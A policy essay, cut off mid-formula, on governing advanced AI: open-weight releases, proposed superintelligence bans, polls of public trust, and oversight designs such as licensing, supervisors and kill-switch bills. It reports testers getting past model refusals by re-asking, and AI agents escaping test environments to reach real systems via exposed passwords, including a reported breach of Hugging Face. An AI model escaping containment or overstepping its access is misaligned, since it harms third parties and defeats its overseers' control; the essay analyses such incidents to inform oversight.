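The disadvantages are that release is permanent and the safeguards inside the model are weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped British and American testers with attacks without refusing.

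In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, and much of the AI industry signed a letter organised by Nvidia opposing the idea. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, said it opposed a blanket ban. Mozilla reports that Washington decided against one. The companies' positions fit their commercial interests fairly well, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. This doesn't show that either company is wrong, but it is a reason to judge their arguments without relying on their good faith.

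An American ban would also have missed most of its targets, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026) notes this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* and argues that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer American models would give honest users a better choice, but a criminal could still pick the least safe model available.

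Open release also spreads less power than it may seem to. Anyone with suitable computers can use and modify a released model, but few can afford to train the next one. Everyone else depends on a handful of developers continuing to publish, and a developer might stop once its models become valuable enough.

### The case for not building it

Supporters of prohibition argue that no institution can be trusted with superintelligence, because none would be able to control it. Even a company with admirable aims and a strict board, they say, would lack the competence. Constraints on the company would not help much either, because a court's power to dismiss its directors would not stop an AI system that has escaped. In August 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a letter that they were investing in "a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict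 or control", according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He reminded them that their companies had promised to stop if their systems became too risky.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to make them stop. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. A British bill has a similar aim, according to *The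 Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

One problem is deciding what to ban. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might describe some models that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies another problem with the bill's list of six "precursor" traits. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do such automation. A narrower bill could fix much of the problem, and Casar has suggested one aimed only at AI that designs better AI.

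The benefits lost to a ban are harder to assess. If superintelligence would cure diseases that present models cannot help with, then under a permanent ban many people would die who could have been saved, and nobody could count them. A pause would do less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow strengthens the case for a pause, because hospitals and businesses that need decades to make good use of existing models would lose less by waiting a few years for better ones.

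Enforcement might be simplest at the start, when only a few companies can train the most capable models. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that stopping that training would not require banning open-weight models, which are too weak to begin improving themselves without help. The writer works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction between open-weight models and the most capable ones is useful. Enforcement would get harder as training became cheaper, and countries would also need to verify that their rivals were complying.

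The proposed agency would still have to enforce the ban, by monitoring the most capable systems throughout their development and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. It would therefore need staff who could recognise a superintelligence, and access to every large data centre in the country. A government with those powers might secretly continue the work it had forbidden to everyone else, and its inspectors would be best placed to hide it.

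Under a prohibition, people would therefore still have to trust the government, but with the power to inspect companies rather than with a superintelligence. An agency that abused its inspections could harass companies or steal their secrets, but voters and courts could overrule it. They might not be able to overrule someone who controlled a superintelligence.

### Can defenders keep up?

Wide access is safer if defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. If attackers gain much more, there is a stronger case for keeping dangerous abilities with a few holders or not building them.

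In September 2026 an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not yet risen to match. By 24 November the NCSC had reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, which it attributed partly to "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

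At least for now, this is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that automated flaw-finding would favour defenders. It also gives some support to their remedy, because the NCSC said the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and that established security practices still worked. The organisations in trouble were mostly those that had neglected basic security.

That may not last. On 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, in which the testers had not planted a flaw.

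Resilience is harder to achieve in biology than in software, because a software company can send out a fix in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to make and test. Axios reported in August that researchers had used AI to develop new viruses. A society might therefore reasonably let many people have a model that finds software flaws, but keep one that designs viruses from nearly everyone.

### How far behind are open models?

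Concentrating advanced AI among a few developers would be more useful if open models were far behind closed ones, because defenders could prepare before everyone else got the same abilities. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer model.

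The gap is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a common scale to compare models' scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count only models the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

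A few months can be valuable, but only to people who use them, as many British hospitals failed to do before the WannaCry attack.

A short gap supports resilience, since any restriction will soon fail, but it can also support prohibition. If most abilities reach the public within half a year, a company that builds a dangerous model is in effect deciding that everyone will soon have one, however carefully it guards its own copy. The choice left would be whether anyone should build it.

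### Does alignment work?

Prohibition is most attractive if nobody can make very capable AI do what its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They expect companies to test AI in unimportant work before trusting it with anything serious, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail early and be shut down.

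The events of 2026 fit this only partly. Martin reports that when models reached real computer systems during security tests that summer, they usually got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The companies found out and the damage was limited, but the models got out during testing that was supposed to reveal such problems safely. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could control much more capable models today. It doesn't show that control is impossible, which supporters of a permanent ban seem to assume.

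Better alignment would weaken the case for prohibition, but it would not make it safe for a single holder to control advanced AI. An AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would do so even if the owner were a dictator, so it would matter even more what the owner wanted and whether other people could veto it.

While the evidence is this uncertain, societies have some reason to prefer choices they can reverse. A legislature can end a pause, and a developer that withholds a model can publish it later, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. The same reasoning counts against giving one holder unchecked control of AI, because a ruler could use it to become impossible to remove.

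## Whom does the public trust, and how much should that count?

Whether to concentrate advanced AI, spread it widely or ban it depends partly on which risks people are willing to take. Most people who would bear those risks have no part in the decision, and the cheapest way to learn what they think is to survey a sample of them.

### One survey in detail

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), and weighted the answers to match the US adult population. They first asked how important it is that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered six or higher and 48% answered ten, though few people would object to an overseer described as responsible.

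The researchers then asked about increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People had to choose one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public–private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among the rest, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. The interest in a multinational partnership is a little surprising because the same people cared a lot about national competition. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 72% were equally concerned about China taking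 the lead.

To see who chose what, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of choosing an answer while holding the other characteristics constant. They compared every answer with "none of the above":

ln(P(answer) ÷ P(none of the above)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as how important someone thinks monitoring is. Raising it by one point multiplies the odds by e^b. For monitoring and the multinational partnership, *b* was 0.208, so each extra point multiplied the odds by about 1.23. The table gives these multipliers for the three attitudes in the model.

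| Answer | Thinks monitoring AI is important | Thinks US leadership is important | Worries about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | No clear effect |
| Public–private partnership | No clear effect | 1.28 | No clear effect |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | No clear effect |
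| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | No clear effect |

People who worried more about China leaned towards the US government and private firms, but they were not clearly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. People in households earning over $50,000 had more than twice the odds of choosing either a multinational or a public–private partnership as those earning under $25,000. Men had about 2.6 times women's odds of choosing private firms or a public–private partnership. Older generations were also much more likely than Generation Z to choose private firms.

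### Did "none of the above" mean "no opinion"?

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one, and they conclude that Americans are broadly open to shared control of AI. But the question was whom people would trust, so "none of the above" could also mean that they trusted no one on the list. The list had no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about the matter would have ticked the same box as people who had thought about it and distrusted everyone.

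Both readings have some support. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to pick an institution, which fits the idea that those who picked none were less interested. Many Americans are also unsure about AI policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 50-state survey in which more than a third of respondents could not say whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough.

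Some people clearly distrust every person and institution that might regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans trusted none of the listed people and institutions to do so. That answer probably reflected both ignorance and distrust, in unknown proportions. The proportions matter because a government could reduce ignorance with an information campaign, but people who distrust every institution would want different institutions or stricter limits on the existing ones.

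### From 2018 to 2026

Americans had doubts about these institutions well before ChatGPT. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018. Of those surveyed, 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. For managing AI, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies and only 26% in the federal government. Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook. News had broken shortly before the survey that a political consultancy had obtained its users' data.

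By autumn 2026, confidence in the companies was low. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey in which 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. The companies may have lost their lead over the government since 2018, but this survey asked about data centres, not about managing AI.

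Neither major US party has gained much public trust on AI. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

A 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, reproduced by Stanford HAI, found that an average of 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary, and Singapore had the highest at 81%.

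Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 76% of Americans surveyed thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. People can distrust a government and still want it to restrain companies they distrust more. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI.

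### How the question changes the ranking

Surveys disagree about which institution people trust most, partly because they offer different choices.

| Survey | What people had to answer | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | How much confidence they had in each actor to develop AI | University researchers and the US military |
| Sargent and colleagues, 2025 | Which one they would trust most to manage and operate AI | None of the above, then the two partnerships |
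| Navigator Research, 2026 | Which three they most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts (48%) and a new federal agency (33%) |

Independent experts could not come first in the RAND survey because they were not on the list. Results also depend on how many choices each person can make. Suppose 60 out of 100 people most want a government agency in charge and 40 most want a company, but all 100 would accept independent experts as their second choice. The experts get no votes if a pollster asks for one name, but come first with 100 if the pollster asks for three.

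People also respond to labels. A "multinational partnership" did well in the RAND survey, but only 21% of Navigator's respondents chose an international organisation "such as one run by the United Nations". Some people may have imagined a partnership of friendly countries when they read the first label and a meeting of rivals when they read the second. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals rather than name a favourite institution. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. Americans tended to choose proposals with governments in charge, but had no clear preference between national and international ones.

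Small changes in wording can matter too. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly". Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* describes another 2025 survey, in which 44% had some or a lot of trust in the United States to regulate it "effectively". Some people may think their government is capable but not responsible, or trust their country more than whoever is running it. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of AI companies' leaders, whereas Quinnipiac had asked how much they trusted those leaders. A person might think a chief executive is fairly honest and still not trust them with such a large decision.

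Some results are more robust. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In most of the countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, respondents also preferred safety to innovation, and this preference affected their choices about four times as much as who was in charge. We can therefore say with some confidence that most Americans want outside checks on AI companies, but we know much less about who they think should do the checking.

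### What is public trust evidence for?

The best reason to take these surveys seriously is that an institution needs some form of consent to govern legitimately. People who might lose their jobs, privacy or lives because of AI have a strong claim to help decide which risks are acceptable, and engineering expertise can't settle that question for them. The surveys also matter for a practical reason because, as Sargent and colleagues argue, the public may resist even a technically sound system of oversight if it distrusts the institution in charge.

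But a survey respondent who ticks "private firms" has not authorised any company to do anything, and may have spent ten seconds on the question. Voters at least know that their choice has consequences, and they can vote differently next time. A favourable survey result therefore does not give an institution the right to rule, though a result showing that it lacks public support is a good reason not to give it unchecked power.

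Public trust is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness. The usual argument that crowds are good judges, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, assumes that people judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If 1,001 people independently judge a developer, each with a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but if each has only a 45% chance, it will be wrong just as often. If they all repeat what they heard from one source, the majority is no more reliable than that source.

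People's judgements of AI institutions may not be well informed or independent. In a poll for the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), 44% of respondents had no opinion of Sam Altman, although nearly everyone will give a pollster an opinion of AI leaders in general. Judgements can also become outdated. Zhang and Dafoe asked about OpenAI in 2018, before it created its for-profit subsidiary.

Distrust can also be mistaken. Zhang and Dafoe cite research showing that only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the health effects of genetically modified foods very well, even though scientists broadly agreed that such foods were safe to eat. Differences in trust between countries also don't show which governments are competent. Britain already had its AI Security Institute, yet only 39% of people there trusted their government to regulate AI, about half the share in Indonesia. These answers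 may depend more on how people feel about their government in general than on how well it can regulate AI.

Asking experts would help only partly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared how much AI researchers and the American public trust institutions, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The researchers gave the United Nations an average of 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. Knowing more about AI doesn't make the researchers better judges of the United Nations.

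### Informing people before asking them

People might give different answers if they knew more. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 Americans that included a quiz about what AI can already do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that people with high scores most wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while those with low scores most wanted the companies developing it to decide.

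This might suggest that informed people trust companies less, but people who often used AI or described themselves as experts were more open to company involvement. People also scored higher on the quiz if they knew about some of AI's dangers, such as its ability to deceive. Different people might have counted as informed if the quiz had been about AI's medical uses.

A citizens' assembly tries to inform people directly. The organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, discuss the evidence over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and voters approved a change that the assembly had recommended. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly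 chosen people to discuss how Europe should approach AI.

Assemblies are best suited to questions about values, such as how long a delay people would accept to make a model safer, or whether they would rather risk a foreign rival getting ahead or a domestic company cutting corners. Members have time to consider the drawbacks of each answer, and unlike politicians, they do not have to raise campaign money.

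The organisers still have a lot of influence, because they choose the question and the speakers. A government that had already decided to build a powerful model could ask an assembly only how to share the benefits. Letting opposing groups each pick some of the speakers, or letting members call their own, would reduce this problem. People who did not take part may also reject the result, because they did not hear the evidence or choose the members.

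Even a well-run assembly could not tell whether a developer was hiding a failed safety test. Its members could decide what evidence a developer must produce before releasing a model, but someone with access to the company's records would still have to check that the evidence was genuine.

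## Which institutional designs reduce how much trust is needed?

A citizens' assembly could decide what evidence a developer must produce, but someone would still have to check that evidence and act on it. A society may not find one institution it can trust with all three tasks, but it can divide them so that if one institution lies or makes a mistake, another is likely to notice and can respond.

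Dividing a job between people reduces how much each of them must be trusted. Shops have one person take payments and another count the till, so the owner does not have to work out which cashiers are honest. The two could still collude to steal, so the owner needs some trust, but less than if one person did both jobs. *Federalist No. 51* similarly recommends giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others.

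Several designs could do this for advanced AI.

| Design | Who decides? | What do they see? | What can they stop? | How does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate builder, checker and stopper | A supervisor the developer cannot dismiss | What the developer's own staff see | A published list of training runs, releases and uses | The supervisor never uses its power |
| Licensing | A regulator, subject to review by a court | Evidence the developer must submit | Any release without a licence | The rules go out of date, or officials approve everything |
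| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | Documents a court demands, and insurers' inspections | Nothing directly, but they can make a release expensive | The harm is more than anyone can pay for |
| Private regulators | Companies that the state licenses | Records the law opens to them | Usually nothing without the state's help | Developers choose the most lenient one |
| Protected whistleblowing | An employee | Whatever the employee comes across at work | Nothing, but the employee can alert someone who can | Nobody speaks up, or nobody listens |
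| Rules that expire | Whoever must renew them | How the rule has worked so far | The rule itself | Officials renew a bad rule or let a good one lapse |

### A supervisor who can say stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting an independent supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, inside each frontier developer. The supervisor could halt a few listed actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. Embedded evaluators already have some of the access a supervisor would need, but they have no power to halt a developer's actions.

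Bank supervision is the model. A supervisor usually asks a question first, then issues a warning, and only then gives an order. The warning works because the bank knows an order could follow.

Regulators don't always use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the supervisor record its decisions not to act, for someone else to review.

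Supervision can also start too late. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites research showing that AI rules concentrate on the stages after release, when developers have already made design choices that are hard to undo. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, states and businesses, and building checks among all four. This could help people notice when an AI system has gained influence nobody meant to give it. But an order to stop an AI system still has to go to a person or company that can carry it out and be penalized for refusing.

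### Licensing under a statute

Licensing requires a developer to prove its case before going ahead, whereas a supervisor checks work as it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares licensing with how the United States approves aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The drug regulator examines a new medicine at several stages, so a serious problem is less likely to go unnoticed until the end.

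Published criteria, deadlines and court review would limit what the regulator could do. When the US government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, its letter did not explain the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out what to fix. Under a licensing statute, the company could have compared its test results with a published standard and asked a judge whether officials had applied it properly.

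Deadlines can make reviews less reliable, however. In 1992 Congress arranged for the US drug regulator to review medicines within set times. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, though officials disputed some of the data. An AI regulator might therefore need the right to extend a deadline once, provided it publishes its reasons.

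A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes fairly close to licensing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling access to them.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was some money to pay with and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer before an accident.

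Suppose a law requires $10 billion of cover. An insurer thinks a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss that large in a given year, and a careless one has a 1% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit,

premium = chance of a claim × size of the claim

The careful developer would pay $10 million a year and the careless one $100 million, so being careful would save $90 million. But if the insurer could not tell them apart and had equal numbers of each, it would charge both $55 million, and being careful would save nothing. This is a problem for AI because insurers have few past accidents to learn from.

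Saving $90 million would persuade few developers to delay a model that could earn billions. Insurance also cannot cover the worst disasters. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than $1 trillion of capital, so they could not pay for one that cost $20 trillion.

Liability is more useful for ordinary harms, such as a faulty medical model that injures patients. A European Union directive on defective products is due to apply to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, although courts can presume this in some difficult cases. They will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

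### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed letting private companies do much of the regulation. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition should encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and they could pay engineers more than a government can.

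Competition could also encourage licensed regulators to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage investments they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government monitor the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that fail.

State legislators have taken up versions of this idea. In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed giving developers certified by approved private bodies a defence against some lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it might make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to get compensation.

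The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also takes this approach. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would see unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months. If the organization found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

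Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as polluting plants in Gujarat once did. But the government could order a second assessment to check the first, much as independent engineers repeated measurements in Gujarat. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

The bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, most companies might refuse the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection would also give verifiers less reason to be careful, so their diligence would depend heavily on the government's willingness to take away licences.

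They would also apply an unusual standard, under which a model's protections would be adequate if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer that predicted enormous benefits, such as a cure for cancer, could therefore justify imposing an enormous risk on people who had not agreed to it.

### Protected whistleblowing

Verifiers can miss things that employees see every day. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An engineer who knew about a skipped test might have had to choose between reporting it and keeping most of their savings.

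California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An ordinary whistleblower law may protect only people who report crimes, and a dangerous act may be legal. But SB 53 might not protect an engineer in another department who discovered the same danger. The law also requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report problems inside the company.

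The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, does not protect whistleblowers, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier draft law of theirs did. The omission is strange because protecting whistleblowers costs the government very little and works even when every official inspector misses a problem.

### Rules that expire

When a rule expires, its supporters must defend it again, by which time people know how it has worked. This is useful for AI because lawmakers have to write rules before they understand the technology well. Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply the same idea to AI agents, which would stop on a set date unless a named owner renewed them.

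Officials can sometimes get around an expiry date. The US law on exports of goods with military uses lapsed in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in place until Congress passed a new law in 2018. An expiry date therefore restrains the government more if the law also bars officials from using other powers to do the same thing.

### A test for any arrangement

Rosenbacke and colleagues' *Who Can Say No?* asks developers, investors, governments and companies that use AI to answer three questions in public:

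1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to review?

Every answer must name the person responsible for the decision, give the date when the arrangement started or will start, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested in front of independent observers. An organisation that has never used or tested its stop mechanism can still give an acceptable answer by saying so.

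These requirements make it harder to reply with a vague promise. The people who wrote them also have something to gain, because three of the four, by their own disclosure, work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

For example, we can apply the test to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which has the power to halt a release.

| What an answer must contain | What outsiders know about the committee |
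|---|---|
| A named owner | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was its chair when the present arrangement began, but it is unclear who would answer for releasing a model despite a warning |
| A date | October 2025 |
| A number | There is no known public count of how many decisions it has challenged or changed |
| A stop that someone has used or tested | None is publicly known |

The committee is part of OpenAI's answer to the first question. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which shows that somebody there could say no. A full answer requires knowing who made that decision and whether the committee could have made it against the chief executive's wishes.

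On the second question, OpenAI's outside assessors can object in public but cannot stop a release. On the third, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The checkers would have to define their review in advance, so that nobody could shorten it later to meet a launch date. If building keeps getting faster and checking does not, problems from one model may still be unresolved when the next one is ready.

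These two numbers cannot show that a model is safe, because a long review can still be a bad one. Naming a person as responsible can also backfire. A surgeon judged by how many patients die may refuse the sickest ones, and an official who fears blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether the person used the available evidence properly, not whether the decision turned out well.

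### What is law in December 2026

Existing laws contain only some of these designs.

| Law or bill | Status | Designs it contains | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Protected whistleblowing | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | A state office separate from the developers, with limited powers to check them | Nobody |
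| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Separate checking and stopping, protected whistleblowing, court review | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Before House committees | Private regulators, orders that expire, court review | The commerce secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | A separate power to stop, court review | The homeland security secretary |

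None of them requires insurance or makes developers get a licence before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's law is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Either state can seek fines, but a fine of around $1 million is small for a company that earns billions.

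The EU's law is stronger. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can examine a model directly and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A first order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. The hearing would have to produce a decision within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

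No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June action against Fable 5, though officials might claim to be acting for a different reason. Courts could not normally review the first order. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge considered it.

The bill would also let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training made it possible to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, only Congress could change the law to cover them.

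The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order them to use it, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, which has lost a third of its staff. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that the OpenAI agents' escape prompted the bill and that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The bill might not have covered that escape, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the agents broke out during training and tests. A court might decide that the exclusion ended once the agents reached another company's computers, but Congress could settle the question by changing a sentence.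 The bill also seems to leave out models that a developer keeps for its own use.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. Trahan is now rewriting it for the next House, which Democrats will control.

The rewrite changes what happens to state laws. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws, and one from Illinois, as targets. Trahan's November version would instead keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State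 AI Laws* (2026). Somebody would have to decide which laws qualify, and the answer would not always be obvious. A state might, for example, require faster reports but accept less detail.

### A disputed release

These designs could work together. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that finds flaws in software. A licensing law requires its safeguards to stop at least 95% of 200 test attacks. In the developer's own tests, the safeguards stopped 194. The regulator assigns an evaluator, paid from a common fund, whose testers spend longer rephrasing their requests. This time the safeguards stop only 182, or 91%.

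| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer applies for a licence, and the evaluator objects in writing |
| 6 | The developer replies that ordinary users would give up sooner than the testers did |
| 8 | An engineer uses a protected channel to tell the regulator that managers left the hardest attacks out of the company's tests |
| 9–20 | A second team repeats the tests without seeing the first team's results |
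| 24 | Both sides argue their case at a hearing |
| 30 | A named official publishes a decision |

The second team finds that the safeguards stop 184 attacks, or 92%. The official refuses a general release but lets hospitals and software makers use the model on the developer's computers to repair their own systems. The refusal lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new finding. The developer can improve the safeguards and apply again, or ask a court whether the official followed the published rule.

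A simple calculation shows why the second team is worth waiting for. Suppose 5% of models that reach this stage are dangerous, and an evaluator objects to 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. After one objection,

P(dangerous) = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

If a second team whose mistakes are independent of the first team's also objects, the probability rises to about 81%. If the second team finds no problem, the probability falls to 5%.

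The regulator also has to compare the costs of being wrong. If holding back a safe model costs *C* and releasing a dangerous one costs *H*, then holding the model back has the lower expected cost when

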